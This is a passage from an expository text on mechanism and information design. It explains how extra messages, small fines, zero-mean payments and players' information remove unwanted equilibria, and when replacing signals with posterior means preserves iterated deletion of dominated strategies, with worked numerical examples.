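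Averaging the best and worst payoffs does not have this form. Whitmeyer shows the problem with a game adapted from a 2002 paper by Indrajit Ray. Two players each choose x or y. Each prefers y if the other plays x with probability above 3/4, and prefers x if that probability is lower. The designer recommends x to both players with probability 1/8, x to the first and y to the second with probability 7/16, and y to the first and x to the second with probability 7/16.

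Both players obeying is an equilibrium, but so is both doing the opposite of what they are told. If the other player does the opposite, a player told to choose x expects the other to play x with probability 7/9, which is more than 3/4, and so prefers y. A player told to choose y knows that the other was told x and will play y, and so prefers x. In this second equilibrium both play y one time in eight, and they never both play x, as they would one time in eight if they obeyed.

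Whitmeyer shows that signals with three possible values for each player can reproduce the obedient outcome without allowing the disobedient one. With a third player, the designer's payoff can be set to 4 for the obedient outcome, 0 for the disobedient one and 2 for every other equilibrium outcome of these signals. A designer who averages her best and worst equilibrium payoffs then values the signals at 3. Any recommendations with an equilibrium that gives her almost 4 also have one that gives her almost 0, so she values them at about 2, and no other recommendations bring her close to 3. A designer who considers only the worst equilibrium values the three-valued signals at 2, and she can also get 2 from recommendations based on a Nash equilibrium.

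### Designing information for the worst equilibrium

Bergemann and Morris (2019) explain in *Information Design* that the standard theory lets the designer choose both the signals and the equilibrium, which is why she can restrict herself to recommendations. But a regulator trying to prevent a bank run may expect the worst equilibrium because she doesn't trust depositors to settle on the one she prefers. She then has to choose signals that maximise her lowest equilibrium payoff, and the argument for using only recommendations no longer holds.

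One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows what a designer loses by using recommendations. Two players decide whether to invest. Each gets 1/2 if both invest, and a player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who invests alone loses 1, except that player 1 gets 1/2 in a good state, which has probability 4%. Player 1 knows the state and player 2 does not. The designer wants at least one of them to invest.

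If the designer could choose the equilibrium, she wouldn't need to send any signals, because both players always investing is an equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium, player 1 invests only in the good state and player 2 never invests.

The designer can improve on this with a chain of situations numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Situation 1 is the good state, and each later situation has 3/7 of the probability of the one before it. Together they have a probability of 7%. The rest of the time, both players learn that none of these situations has occurred. Player 1 can recognise situation 1 but cannot tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. Player 2 cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4.

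Iterated deletion then works along the chain. Player 1 invests in situation 1 because it is dominant. When player 2 learns that the situation is 1 or 2, the probability of 1 is 7/10, so investing brings at least

7/10 × 1/2 − 3/10 = 1/20,

and player 2 invests. When player 1 learns that the situation is 2 or 3, the probability that player 2 invests is at least 7/10, so player 1 invests as well, and so on. Both players therefore invest with a probability of at least 7%. By changing the ratio between successive situations, the designer can raise this guarantee as close to 8% as she likes, but no higher.

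Suppose she replaced the whole chain with a recommendation to invest in all the numbered situations. Player 2 would then know only that the state was good with probability 4/7. If player 1 invested only in the good state, player 2 would expect 4/7 × 1/2 − 3/7 = −1/7 from investing and would not invest. Player 1 would then be right not to invest in the bad state. The bad equilibrium would therefore exist again, and the guaranteed probability of investment would fall to 4%.

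Other researchers have developed methods for this kind of problem. In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva describe signals by the belief hierarchies they produce. Their method works for various rules about which equilibrium the players choose, and they use it to find the best signals in an investment game when players choose the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. In 2024, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi studied private signals in two-action games where each player gains more from an action when more of the others take it.

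In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) study public announcements, such as bank stress test results, to investors who also have private information. The regulator assumes that investors will play the strategies that are worst for her among those that survive iterated deletion. They find that her best policy leads all investors to take the same action in each state, but doesn't let them work out why the others are taking it. Some invest because they think the bank is sound, and others because they expect the first group to invest.

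A pass or fail grade, which is in effect a recommendation, is enough if no announcement can change which investors are more optimistic than others. This holds even though the regulator expects investors to play the worst equilibrium. If an announcement can reverse which investors are more optimistic, she may be able to prevent more defaults by disclosing more than the grade.

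## How extra messages, payments or information remove unwanted equilibria

The simplest remedy for unwanted equilibria is to put back some of the messages that the revelation principle deletes.

### Reports and objections

If any mechanism fully implements a rule, a designer can also do so by starting with an incentive-compatible direct mechanism and adding messages until no unwanted equilibrium remains. Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1990) proved this as the *augmented revelation principle*. In the earlier example with two ways of dividing the goods, the planner removed the unwanted equilibrium by letting agent 2 object.

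Whether such objections exist depends on the Bayesian monotonicity condition described earlier, which Matthew Jackson put into its standard form in 1991. Let f be the desired rule, which assigns an outcome to each combination of types t, and let a *deception* α replace each player's type with a possibly false report. The condition requires that for every deception that changes the outcome, there is a player i and an alternative y, which assigns an outcome to each combination of the others' reports, such that

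E[u_i(f(t), t_i) | t_i] ≥ E[u_i(y(t_−i), t_i) | t_i] for every type t_i, and

E[u_i(f(α(t)), t_i) | t_i] < E[u_i(y(α_−i(t_−i)), t_i) | t_i] for at least one type t_i.

Player i objects by asking for y. In the earlier example, agent 1 always claims to be fussy under α, and y swaps the two divisions. If agent 2 values Y at 1 and X at 0, both sides of the first inequality equal 1/2, and the two sides of the second are 0 and 1.

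A rule must satisfy the condition to be fully implementable. Take a mechanism that fully implements f, and suppose the players behave as though their types were α(t), which leads to a wrong outcome. This behavior cannot be an equilibrium, so some type of some player must gain by sending a different message. Let y be the outcomes that this message produces when the others play their original strategies. The player can then gain by asking for y under the deception, but not in the original equilibrium, where no player gains by deviating.

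Jackson also proved a converse for "economic" environments, where at least two players would always prefer some other outcome. In these environments, incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity are sufficient for full implementation if there are at least three players. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2024) describes the mechanism used in the proof. Players report their types and may propose an alternative, which the planner adopts only if it would not benefit any type of the proposer when the others are honest. If several players depart from the expected form of message, numbers in their messages determine a winner, who chooses the outcome.

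The contest is meant to rule out equilibria. In its simplest version, an *integer game*, whoever names the highest integer wins. A losing player can always name a higher one, so the game has no equilibrium if the players want different outcomes. A *modulo game* uses a finite set of numbers. Two players might each name 1 or 2, with player 1 winning if the sum is even and player 2 winning if it is odd. The loser always wants to switch, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. But it does have one in which both players choose at random, and this may produce outcomes the planner doesn't want.

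Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, complained that reliance on "unnatural features" such as integer games compromised the literature, and that modulo games worked only because theorists arbitrarily excluded mixed strategies. Maskin and Sjostrom reply that the theory's first task is to find out which rules can be implemented at all, and that a mechanism designed to work for almost all such rules is bound to be complicated. Sometimes no simple mechanism exists, and they cite an example by Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen. It has only two outcomes and two types per player, but every mechanism that implements the rule needs infinitely many messages.

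The planner may also want to break the mechanism's rules. An objection may reveal something about the players' types that makes the planner want to ignore it, and a planner may not want to let the winner of an integer game take everything. If the players expect the planner to break the rules, the threat of an objection or a contest no longer deters them.

### Small fines over many rounds

Abreu and Matsushima avoid integer games by accepting a small probability of the wrong outcome, an approach called *virtual implementation*. Their model has at least three players who know one another's preferences. Under very weak assumptions, a finite mechanism can virtually implement any rule that selects one outcome in each state, using only iterated deletion. The deletion also removes unwanted mixed equilibria.

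We can apply their method to Whitmeyer's example of two agents who each want to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies. Each agent now sends 101 reports of their type, numbered 0 to 100, all at once.

1. With probability 2% for each agent, only that agent's report 0 counts, and the outcome combines it with C in the other agent's place. The agent then gets 0 for honesty and −1 for lying.
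2. With the remaining probability of 96%, the mechanism picks a number from 1 to 100 at random and uses both agents' reports with that number.
3. An agent whose later reports contradict their own report 0 pays a fine of 0.015, unless the other agent's reports did so at a lower number.

Lying in report 0 costs an agent 0.02 and can save at most the 0.015 fine, so the first round of deletion removes it.

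Report 1 counts with probability 0.96%. If both agents lie in it, an agent who switches to honesty there loses 0.0096 but avoids the fine, because the other agent is now the first to contradict their report 0. If the other agent is honest in report 1, an agent who switches from lying to honesty gains 0.0096 and cannot face a larger fine. The second round therefore deletes lies in report 1, the third deletes lies in report 2, and so on. After 101 rounds only complete honesty is left, and nobody pays a fine.

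The principal's expected payoff is 0.96 × 4 + 0.04 × 2 = 3.92. She can get closer to 4 by testing report 0 less often, but she must then lower the fine and ask for more reports. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) uses a similar division into rounds for agents who can present evidence. With at least three agents, the designer can keep the payments below any chosen limit.

Critics object that the method requires too many steps of reasoning. Maskin and Sjostrom trace this objection to a 1992 note by Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal. Suppose each agent got 1 instead of 0 when both lied. The mechanism would still work with 200 numbered reports after report 0. But if both agents lied in all 200, each would gain 0.96 and pay a fine of only 0.015. Only a chain of 201 deductions prevents this, and each agent must trust the other to follow it.

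Some problems need far fewer steps. *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) gives conditions under which two rounds of deletion are enough. Its mechanisms use a small set of messages that doesn't grow as the approximation improves. In Whitmeyer's example, adding the message C implemented the rule exactly, also in two rounds.

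Kunimoto and Serrano (2010) explain that when players have private information, iterated deletion can implement a rule, even approximately, only if the rule is incentive compatible and satisfies a "measurability" condition. Roughly, this condition lets the rule treat two types of a player differently only if the types differ in their preferences or in their beliefs about other players' types, where those other types must themselves be distinguishable in this way. *Virtual Bayesian Implementation* gives an example of a rule that a mechanism can implement exactly in Bayesian Nash equilibrium but that iterated deletion cannot even approximate.

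Such rules may be unusual. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007) find in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information* that with at least three alternatives, iterated deletion can generically approximate any incentive-compatible rule. The planner needs to know only which first-order beliefs the players might have about one another's payoff types.

### Payments that average zero

A designer who can use money can remove unwanted equilibria by changing only the payments in the direct mechanism. Whitmeyer proves this for agents with private values and independent types whose payoffs are additive in money. For any equilibrium of any mechanism in this setting, some direct mechanism has truthful reporting as its only equilibrium and gives the designer almost the same payoff. She therefore doesn't have to assume that the agents will play the equilibrium she prefers.

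Consider the private-values version of Whitmeyer's example, in which each agent is type 0 with probability 9/10. An honest agent gets 0 if the other reports 0 and −1 if the other reports 1, and a lying agent gets the reverse. To remove the lying equilibrium, let agent 2 pay agent 1 the following amounts, where a negative number is a payment from agent 1 to agent 2:

| | Agent 2 reports 0 | Agent 2 reports 1 |
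|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 reports 0** | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| **Agent 1 reports 1** | −0.18 | 1.62 |

We calculate these amounts by subtracting the probability of type 1 from each report, which gives 0.9 for a report of 1 and −0.1 for a report of 0. We then multiply the two agents' numbers and double the result.

If agent 2 is honest, agent 1's expected payment is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0 from reporting 0, and −0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0 from reporting 1. Agent 2's expected payment is also zero when agent 1 is honest, so the payments don't affect either agent's incentives in the honest equilibrium.

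The payments do matter when the agents lie. Type 0 of agent 2 now earns 0.8 more by being honest than by lying, whatever agent 1 reports. For example, if agent 1 reports 1, lying earns 0 − 1.62 = −1.62 and honesty earns −1 + 0.18 = −0.82. Iterated deletion therefore removes lying for this type. Agent 2 then reports 1 at most one time in ten, so honesty is best for agent 1 and for agent 2's other type, and it is the only strategy that survives deletion.

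In general, Whitmeyer pairs up reports by different agents, adds a product of this kind for each pair, and makes the payments large. If agents cared only about these payments, they would have to send each report as often as honest agents would, because otherwise someone could gain by deviating. (This may not hold for one agent whose reports are not all paired, so that agent's payments grow more slowly than the others'.) When the payments are large enough, the frequency of each report in every equilibrium of the full mechanism is close to its frequency under honest reporting.

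With private values and independent types, an agent cares how often the others send each report, not whether those reports are true. If the frequencies are close to those that truthful reporting would produce, honesty is the agent's best reply, provided that it is strictly better than lying when the others are honest. If it is only equally good, the designer can use, with a small probability, a second mechanism in which honesty is strictly dominant, which makes the result approximate.

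The adjustments don't change what honest agents expect to pay, so agents who were willing to take part still are. But the actual payments may be very large, and like the side bets used to extract surplus, they require agents to be risk-neutral and able to afford losses. The designer must also know the prior. In the example, if type 1 actually had probability 1/5, agent 1 would expect to receive 0.18 from reporting 1 and to pay 0.02 for reporting 0. Larger adjustments would magnify this error.

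Ollár and Penta's results on full implementation (2017, 2023) require less knowledge of beliefs and allow one agent's information to affect another's value. The 2017 results, however, need smooth payoffs and limits on how strongly others' reports affect an agent's incentives. The 2023 paper covers agents whose types come from the same unknown distribution.

Such limits can rule out misreporting. Suppose two agents report numbers, and each agent's best report differs from the truth by at most half as much as the other's report does. If neither can misreport by more than 1, neither will want to misreport by more than 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, until only truthful reports remain. Whitmeyer's payments work without smoothness but require private values, independent types and a known prior.

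### What players know about each other

Better-informed players can also expose a deception. Suppose either the east or the west bridge in a city is damaged, with equal probability. An engineer knows which one is damaged but doesn't care which one the city repairs. If the city repairs whichever bridge the engineer names, always naming the damaged bridge is an equilibrium, but so is always naming the other one.

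Letting a resident object doesn't help if the resident knows nothing about the damage. Any mechanism with an equilibrium in which the city always repairs the right bridge also has one in which it always repairs the wrong bridge. In the second equilibrium, the engineer acts as though the west bridge were damaged when the east one is, and vice versa. The resident faces the same messages with the same frequencies, and the engineer is just as well off, so neither gains by deviating. The rule violates Bayesian monotonicity because no objection can expose this deception.

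Now suppose the resident lives near the east bridge and hears creaking with probability 36% if that bridge is damaged and 4% if the west one is. The probability that the east bridge is damaged is then 90% after creaking and 40% after silence. The city lets the resident bet against the engineer on which bridge the engineer will name. A bet on west wins 1 or loses 3, and a bet on east wins 1 or loses 10. The resident's expected winnings are:

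| | After creaking | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on west, engineer honest** | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| **Bet on east, engineer honest** | −0.1 | −5.6 |
| **Bet on west, engineer always wrong** | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| **Bet on east, engineer always wrong** | −8.9 | −3.4 |

If the engineer is honest, the resident declines both bets. If the engineer always names the wrong bridge, the resident bets on west after hearing creaking. But the engineer would then do better by naming the east bridge when it is damaged, winning 3 from the resident instead of losing 1, so always naming the wrong bridge is no longer an equilibrium. Always naming the same bridge is no longer an equilibrium either, because the resident would bet on that bridge and the engineer would want to name the other.

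Honesty is now the only equilibrium in which the engineer doesn't randomise. Another equilibrium remains in which the engineer tosses a coin, since the resident would then decline both bets. Iterated deletion can't rule it out, because knowing which bridge is damaged doesn't change the engineer's preferences and hearing creaking doesn't change the resident's. The rule therefore fails the measurability condition.

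Yan proves more generally that information about other players can make full implementation possible, although, as we saw earlier, it never makes partial implementation easier.

In Yan's construction, the objector asks to swap the outcomes for two combinations of the other players' types. The objector prefers the outcome for the first combination and has a signal suggesting that it is the true one. If the others are honest, the swap will probably make the objector worse off. But if they are pretending to have the second combination, the swap restores the outcome the objector prefers.

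The theorem assumes that signals are sufficiently accurate, that each unwanted deception has a different objector, and that honesty is a dominant strategy for the objectors. Yan's proof also considers each value of the signal separately, which is appropriate if the planner knows what the objector observed. If the planner does not know, the objection must be unattractive to an honest objector after every signal, as the bet on west is after both creaking and silence.

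The posterior-mean reduction discards this kind of information. The creaking doesn't affect how much any outcome is worth to the resident, so the reduction merges creaking and silence into one type. Even if the model keeps the engineer's information, a resident of this merged type expects the engineer to name each bridge half the time, whether the engineer is always honest or always wrong. The bet on west is then worth −1 and the bet on east −4.5, so the resident declines both. The simplified model therefore has an equilibrium that the original model lacks, in which the city always repairs the wrong bridge.

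## When iterated deletion of dominated strategies justifies the reduction

In several of the mechanisms above, truthful reporting was the only strategy that survived iterated deletion, so the designer didn't have to rely on players choosing a good equilibrium. A modeller who replaces signals with posterior means may not have the same assurance, because the reduction changes what players know about theta_i, so deletion may remove different actions in the original and reduced models.

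### Deletion round by round

*Interim correlated rationalizability* defines deletion for games with private information. At the start, every type has all its actions. In each round, an action survives for type t_i only if it is a best reply to some *forecast*, which is a joint probability distribution over the other players' types, their actions and the state (the list of all the unknown quantities). A forecast must meet two conditions:

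1. It agrees with t_i's beliefs about the other players' types and the state.
2. It gives positive probability only to actions that survived the previous round for the types taking them.

Actions that survive every round are *interim correlated rationalizable*. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris note that strict dominance gives the same result. In that version, each round removes an action if another action, or a mixture of actions, does strictly better under every forecast that meets the two conditions. Every action that a type plays in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium survives, because the equilibrium supplies a suitable forecast. So if only one action survives for each type, the game has only one equilibrium.

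*Interim independent rationalizability* adds a third condition, that the other players' actions are independent of the state and of one another given their types. Ely and Pęski needed their extended hierarchies for the two-player version of this concept.

The main theorem is that two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same interim correlated rationalizable actions, even if they come from different type spaces. The proof is by induction. In the first round, the other players' actions may depend on the state in any way, so only t_i's first-order belief, the probability it assigns to each state, matters.

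For the second round, suppose types t and t′ have the same second-order beliefs, and an action is a best reply to one of t's forecasts. Group the other players' types by their first-order beliefs. For each group and each state, average the actions that t expects from the types in the group. Then let t′ expect this average from every type with that group's first-order beliefs.

The new forecast uses only surviving actions, because all the types in a group had the same survivors after the first round. It also gives the same joint distribution of actions and states as the old one, because t and t′ assign the same probability to each combination of group and state. The action is therefore a best reply for t′ too. The same argument applies in each later round, with beliefs one order higher.

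### Same equilibria, different survivors

The theorem lets a modeller replace a type with its belief hierarchy, but replacing theta_i with its posterior mean changes that hierarchy at the first order. For example, a player who thought 0 and 1 equally likely becomes certain that the value is 1/2.

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris give an example in which this matters. The unknown theta is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and neither player has any information about it. Player 2 gets 0 whatever happens. Player 1's payoffs are:

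| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses U** | theta | 1 − theta |
| **Player 1 chooses D** | 3/5 | 3/5 |

In the reduced model, theta is 1/2, so U gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2 against either of player 2's actions. D strictly dominates U, so the first round of deletion removes U. In the original model, player 1 can forecast that player 2 will choose L whenever theta is 1 and R whenever theta is 0. U would then always give a payoff of 1, so it survives.

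This example satisfies both baseline conditions: the payoffs are affine in theta, and independence holds because the players have no signals. The two models are therefore outcome-equivalent, and player 1 chooses D in every equilibrium of both. In equilibrium, player 2's action cannot vary with theta because player 2 has no information about it. But the definition allows player 1 to forecast that player 2's action is related to theta, even if the model doesn't explain why.

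Suppose two players can bet on a coin toss that neither has seen. Placing a bet costs 1, and if both players bet, the loser also pays the winner 3. A bettor ends up with 2 or −4 if both bet, and −1 if the other declines. Each player can suspect that the other will bet exactly when the other is going to lose. Betting is then worth 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so it survives for both players, even though each loses 1 on average when both bet.

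Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris defend the definition by treating nature as another player. They see no reason why player 1's uncertainty about player 2's choice must be independent of the uncertainty about the state, if player 1 doesn't know what determines that choice. They add that a definition allowing correlation among players but not with nature would depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a third player knows how the coin landed but takes an action that affects nobody. Player 1 could then believe that player 2's action is correlated with the third player's, and so again expect player 2 to bet at the wrong times.

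Interim independent rationalizability removes both U and betting from these examples, but its predictions can change when redundant types are added. Suppose that in the first example each player privately sees a coin, as in Ely and Pęski's game, and the coins match with probability 2/3 if theta is 1 and 1/3 if theta is 0. If player 1 sees heads, she can believe that player 2 plays L after seeing heads and R after seeing tails. U then has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is more than 3/5, so it survives.

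Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues (2011), in *Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information*, trace the difference between the two concepts to their assumptions. Given the players' belief hierarchies, the correlated version assumes only rationality and common belief in rationality. The independent version also assumes that players regard the state and the other's action as independent, given the other's information and beliefs, and that there is common belief in this. This additional assumption rules out less when the model describes more of the other player's information.

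### A rule for using posterior means

Under the baseline conditions, we can compare the survivors in the two models one round at a time. Before deletion they are the same. Suppose that after some round, every action that survives for type m in the reduced model also survives in the original for every signal with posterior mean m. Now take an action a_i that survives the next round for type m. For some forecast of what each type of the other players does, a_i maximises

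F_i(a_i) + G_i(a_i) × m,

where F_i and G_i are again the averages of f_i and g_i over the other players' actions.

In the original model, suppose player i expects the others to respond to each signal as they respond to its posterior mean in the forecast. By assumption, these responses have survived so far. The others' signals are independent of theta_i, so their actions are too, and player i's expected payoff is the same expression as before. Therefore a_i survives in the original model for every signal with posterior mean m.

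Every action that survives in the reduced model therefore survives in the original, where other actions, such as U, may also survive. If deletion in the original model leaves one action for each signal, the same actions must survive in the reduced model, because every type in a finite game has at least one surviving action. Signals with equal posterior means must then lead to the same action, each model has only one equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same. In that case, the modeller can use posterior means without choosing an equilibrium or even assuming that the players have reached one.

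Solving only the reduced model proves less. Suppose that in the betting game a separate coin determines whether each player gains or loses 3 when both bet. The players' unknown quantities are now independent, so the baseline conditions hold. In the reduced model each gain is exactly 0 and betting costs 1, so deletion leaves only not betting. By outcome equivalence, nobody bets in any equilibrium of the original game. But betting survives deletion in the original game, since each player can still expect the other to bet at the right moments. The reduced model's prediction therefore holds for players in equilibrium, but not for all players who are rational and trust one another to be rational.

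With two players, if player i's forecast cannot link the other player's action to theta_i beyond what the signals explain, player i's expected payoff is F_i + G_i × m_i in both models. The same actions then survive in both, by the same averaging over signals as in the proof of outcome equivalence. So under the baseline conditions, the actions that survive in the reduced model are those that are interim independent rationalizable in the original. The reduced model misses exactly the actions that survive in the original only when forecasts can include such a link.

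Outside the baseline conditions, iterated deletion may solve the reduced model without predicting the original game's equilibria. In Ely and Pęski's two-coin game, the reduced model is dominance-solvable, but the players can coordinate in the original game.

### Games where both models delete the same actions

The additional survivors exist because the other players' actions can change how much theta_i matters to player i. Suppose instead that theta_i multiplies a function of player i's own action alone, so the payoff is

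f_i(a) + g_i(a_i) × theta_i.

Player i's expected payoff is E[f_i(a)] + g_i(a_i) × m_i, whatever connection player i suspects between theta_i and the others' actions. Those actions therefore affect the expected payoff only through their frequencies.

Suppose also that player i's beliefs about the others' posterior means depend on s_i only through m_i. If the same strategies survive a given round of deletion in both models, player i can expect the same frequencies of actions in both, so the same strategies also survive the next round. Solving the reduced model therefore solves the original. The signals need not be independent, provided that the reduced model keeps the joint distribution of posterior means.

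The harbour game has payoffs of this form, because a firm that invests gets theta_i whether or not its neighbour invests. The argument would still hold if the payoffs also included a term in which theta_i multiplies only the other players' actions, because such a term doesn't affect player i's choice.

Additional survivors also make no difference in games with *strategic complements*, where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. If this is true for every possible value of theta_i, the forecast most favourable to a high action is that the others take their highest surviving actions in every state. Linking their actions to theta_i cannot make it more favourable. Under the baseline conditions, both models then have the same highest and lowest surviving actions in each round, so if one model is dominance-solvable, so is the other. The betting game doesn't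 qualify, because the other player's bet makes betting more attractive to a player who will win and less attractive to one who will lose.

In *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025) study games with strategic complements and a continuum of players. They prove that equilibrium is unique if and only if one interim correlated rationalizable action remains for each player and each belief. Counting equilibria is therefore enough to tell whether deletion will solve the game, because all behaviour that survives deletion lies between a lowest and a highest equilibrium.

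### Merging types that end with the same action

Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, show that merging two signals can undo iterated deletion, even if deletion leaves the same action after both. Their example is a version of Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game. Two players each choose a or b. Each gets 0 if their choices differ and 1 if both choose b. If both choose a, each gets 1 in a good state and −1 in a bad state, which has a probability of, say, 10%.

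The players' types form a chain numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, alternating between player 1 and player 2. Type 0 knows that the state is bad, so b is dominant. Type 1 assigns probability 1/1.9, or about 53%, to facing type 0, so it also prefers b. Each later type assigns the same probability to facing the type before it, so deletion removes a for every type in turn.

Only b survives for every type, but merging all the types into one changes this result. The merged type knows only that the state is bad with probability 10%. If it expects the other player to choose a, then a is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and b is worth 0. Both actions now survive, because the merged model omits the chain of beliefs that eliminated a.

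Keeping a record of which actions survived each round is safer. Gossner and Veiel prove that when every player has two actions, merging types with the same complete record and averaging their beliefs preserves every round of deletion. With more actions, the averaging can create new best replies. Suppose a player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent chooses x | Opponent chooses y | Opponent chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
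| **a** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **c** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

One type knows that the opponent will choose x or y, and another knows that the opponent will choose x or z. For both types, a and b can be best replies but c cannot. A merged type that gives each situation probability 1/2 can expect y or z, each with probability 1/2. Then a and b each have an expected payoff of 1/2, and c is the best reply. Gossner and Veiel fix this by adding a finite set of tags to the record to distinguish such beliefs.

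In *Strategic Type Spaces*, Gossner and Veiel prove that the record without tags is the smallest label from which a modeller can compute every round of deletion in a given game. Several beliefs may share a label, and the modeller does not have to average them. Unlike a posterior mean, which stays the same when the payoffs change, a record of deletions applies to only one game.

### Weak dominance in a second-price auction

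In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other bid, the standard advice is to bid one's own value. This seems to require no forecast of what the rival will do. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to a bidder, so the posterior mean is 50. In the reduced model, the bidder knows it is worth 50. A bid of 50 wins exactly when the price is below 50, so no other bid can do better.

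In the original model, suppose the bidder expects the rival to bid 40 when the painting is worth 0 to the bidder and 60 when it is worth 100. A bid of 50 then wins only when the painting is worthless, at a price of 40, and loses 20 on average. A bid below 40 loses nothing. A bid above 60 breaks even on average, since it loses 40 half the time and gains 40 the other half.

The bidder's payoff in the auction is affine in theta_i, but theta_i affects the payoff only if the bidder wins, which depends on the rival's bid. If the rival's signal is independent of the bidder's value, everyone bidding their posterior mean is still an equilibrium, but that bid is no longer sure to be best whatever the rival does. If the rival knows something about the bidder's value, the loss of 20 can occur in practice.

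The auction also fails the rule because the advice rests on *weak* dominance. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* defines a strategy as weakly dominating another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. In the reduced model, bids of 30 and 50 both lose to a rival's bid of 60, and bids of 50 and 70 both win at the same price against a rival's bid of 20. No bid is strictly worse than 50 in every case, so strict deletion removes nothing.

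Iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies would solve the reduced model, but in general its result depends on the order of deletion. Consider this game, with player 1's payoffs first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we delete Top first, Right weakly dominates Left, and once we delete Left, player 1 gets 2. If we delete Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and once we delete Right, player 1 gets 1. If we delete Top and Bottom together, player 2 is indifferent and the process stops with both columns remaining. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) observes that it can therefore be better not to delete every weakly dominated strategy at once.

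In finite games, the order in which strictly dominated actions are deleted does not affect the result. An action that is worse than another against every combination of opponents' actions stays worse when some combinations are deleted, and if the action that dominated it is deleted, a better one still remains. *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (2010) credits the original proof to Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel in 1990. Weak dominance, however, may depend on a single combination against which one action is strictly better, and deletion can remove that combination.

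*Order independence for iterated weak dominance* (Marx and Swinkels, 1997) defines a "nice" form of weak dominance for which the order of deletion doesn't matter. It requires that whenever two strategies give their own player the same payoff, they also give everyone else the same payoffs. The second-price auction doesn't meet this requirement because, against a rival who bids 60, bids of 30 and 50 both give the bidder nothing, but the rival pays 30 after the first and 50 after the second.

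In infinite games, the order of deletion can matter even with strict dominance. If a player names any number below 1 and receives that amount, every choice is strictly dominated by a higher number, so deletion could end with almost any set of choices left. Dufwenberg and Stegeman (1999), in *When Order Matters for Iterated Strict Dominance*, prove that the order doesn't matter if strategy spaces are compact and payoffs are continuous. Their result doesn't cover auctions that allow any bid, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loss into a win, which makes payoffs discontinuous.

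A small change to the auction, of the kind Bergemann and Morris (2009) make in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, can make honesty strictly best for bidders who know their values. Here, suppose that with a small probability the auctioneer ignores the competition and picks one bidder at random. If that bidder reported r, they get the painting with probability r% at a price of r/2. A bidder who knows that the painting is worth v then has an expected gain of (r/100) × (v − r/2), which only r = v maximises. In the reduced model, honesty therefore strictly dominates every other bid.

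The original model is still not dominance-solvable. Suppose both bidders have values of 0 or 100, independently, with no further information, and bids must be whole numbers. A bid of 40 is a best reply if the rival bids 41 when the painting is worth 0 to the bidder and 60 when it is worth 100. A bid of 60 is a best reply if the rival instead bids 40 and 59 in those cases. Similar forecasts justify the bids in between, so every bid from 40 to 60 survives. Making the dominance strict in the reduced model therefore doesn't help as long as the rival's bid still determines whether theta_i affects bidder i's payoff.

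### Mechanisms in which only the truth survives

Bergemann and Morris ask when deletion leaves only honest reports in a direct mechanism, whatever the players believe about one another's types. In their main example, I agents share a public good. Each knows a number theta_i between 0 and 1, and agent i's value for each unit of the good is

theta_i + γ × (the sum of the others' theta_j),

where γ, which is at least 0, measures how much the others' information matters. Providing x units costs x²/2. The planner provides the amount that would be efficient if the reports were true and charges each agent a payment that depends on all the reports.

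Let r_i be agent i's report. With the right payments, agent i's expected payoff is proportional to

(theta_i + γ Σ theta_j)(r_i + Σ r_j) − γ r_i Σ r_j − r_i²/2,

where the sums run over the other agents. Setting the derivative with respect to r_i to zero gives the best report:

r_i = theta_i + γ Σ (theta_j − r_j).

If the other agents report honestly, agent i does strictly best by reporting honestly too, whatever their types. If they understate their types, agent i does best by overstating its own type by γ times their total understatement, which corrects the planner's estimate of agent i's value.

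Before any deletion, a report can differ from the truth by at most 1. The other agents' errors therefore add up to at most I − 1, and agent i never wants to misreport by more than γ(I − 1). The limit then shrinks by the same factor in every round, as it did in the earlier example with a factor of 1/2. With three agents and γ = 0.3, the factor is 0.6:

| Rounds of deletion | Largest surviving lie |
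|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 0.078 |

After five rounds, about 8% of the original range is left. If γ is below 1/(I − 1), the range shrinks to zero and only truthful reports survive. Every equilibrium is then truthful for every type space, so the direct mechanism has no unwanted equilibria and the planner doesn't need to know a prior.

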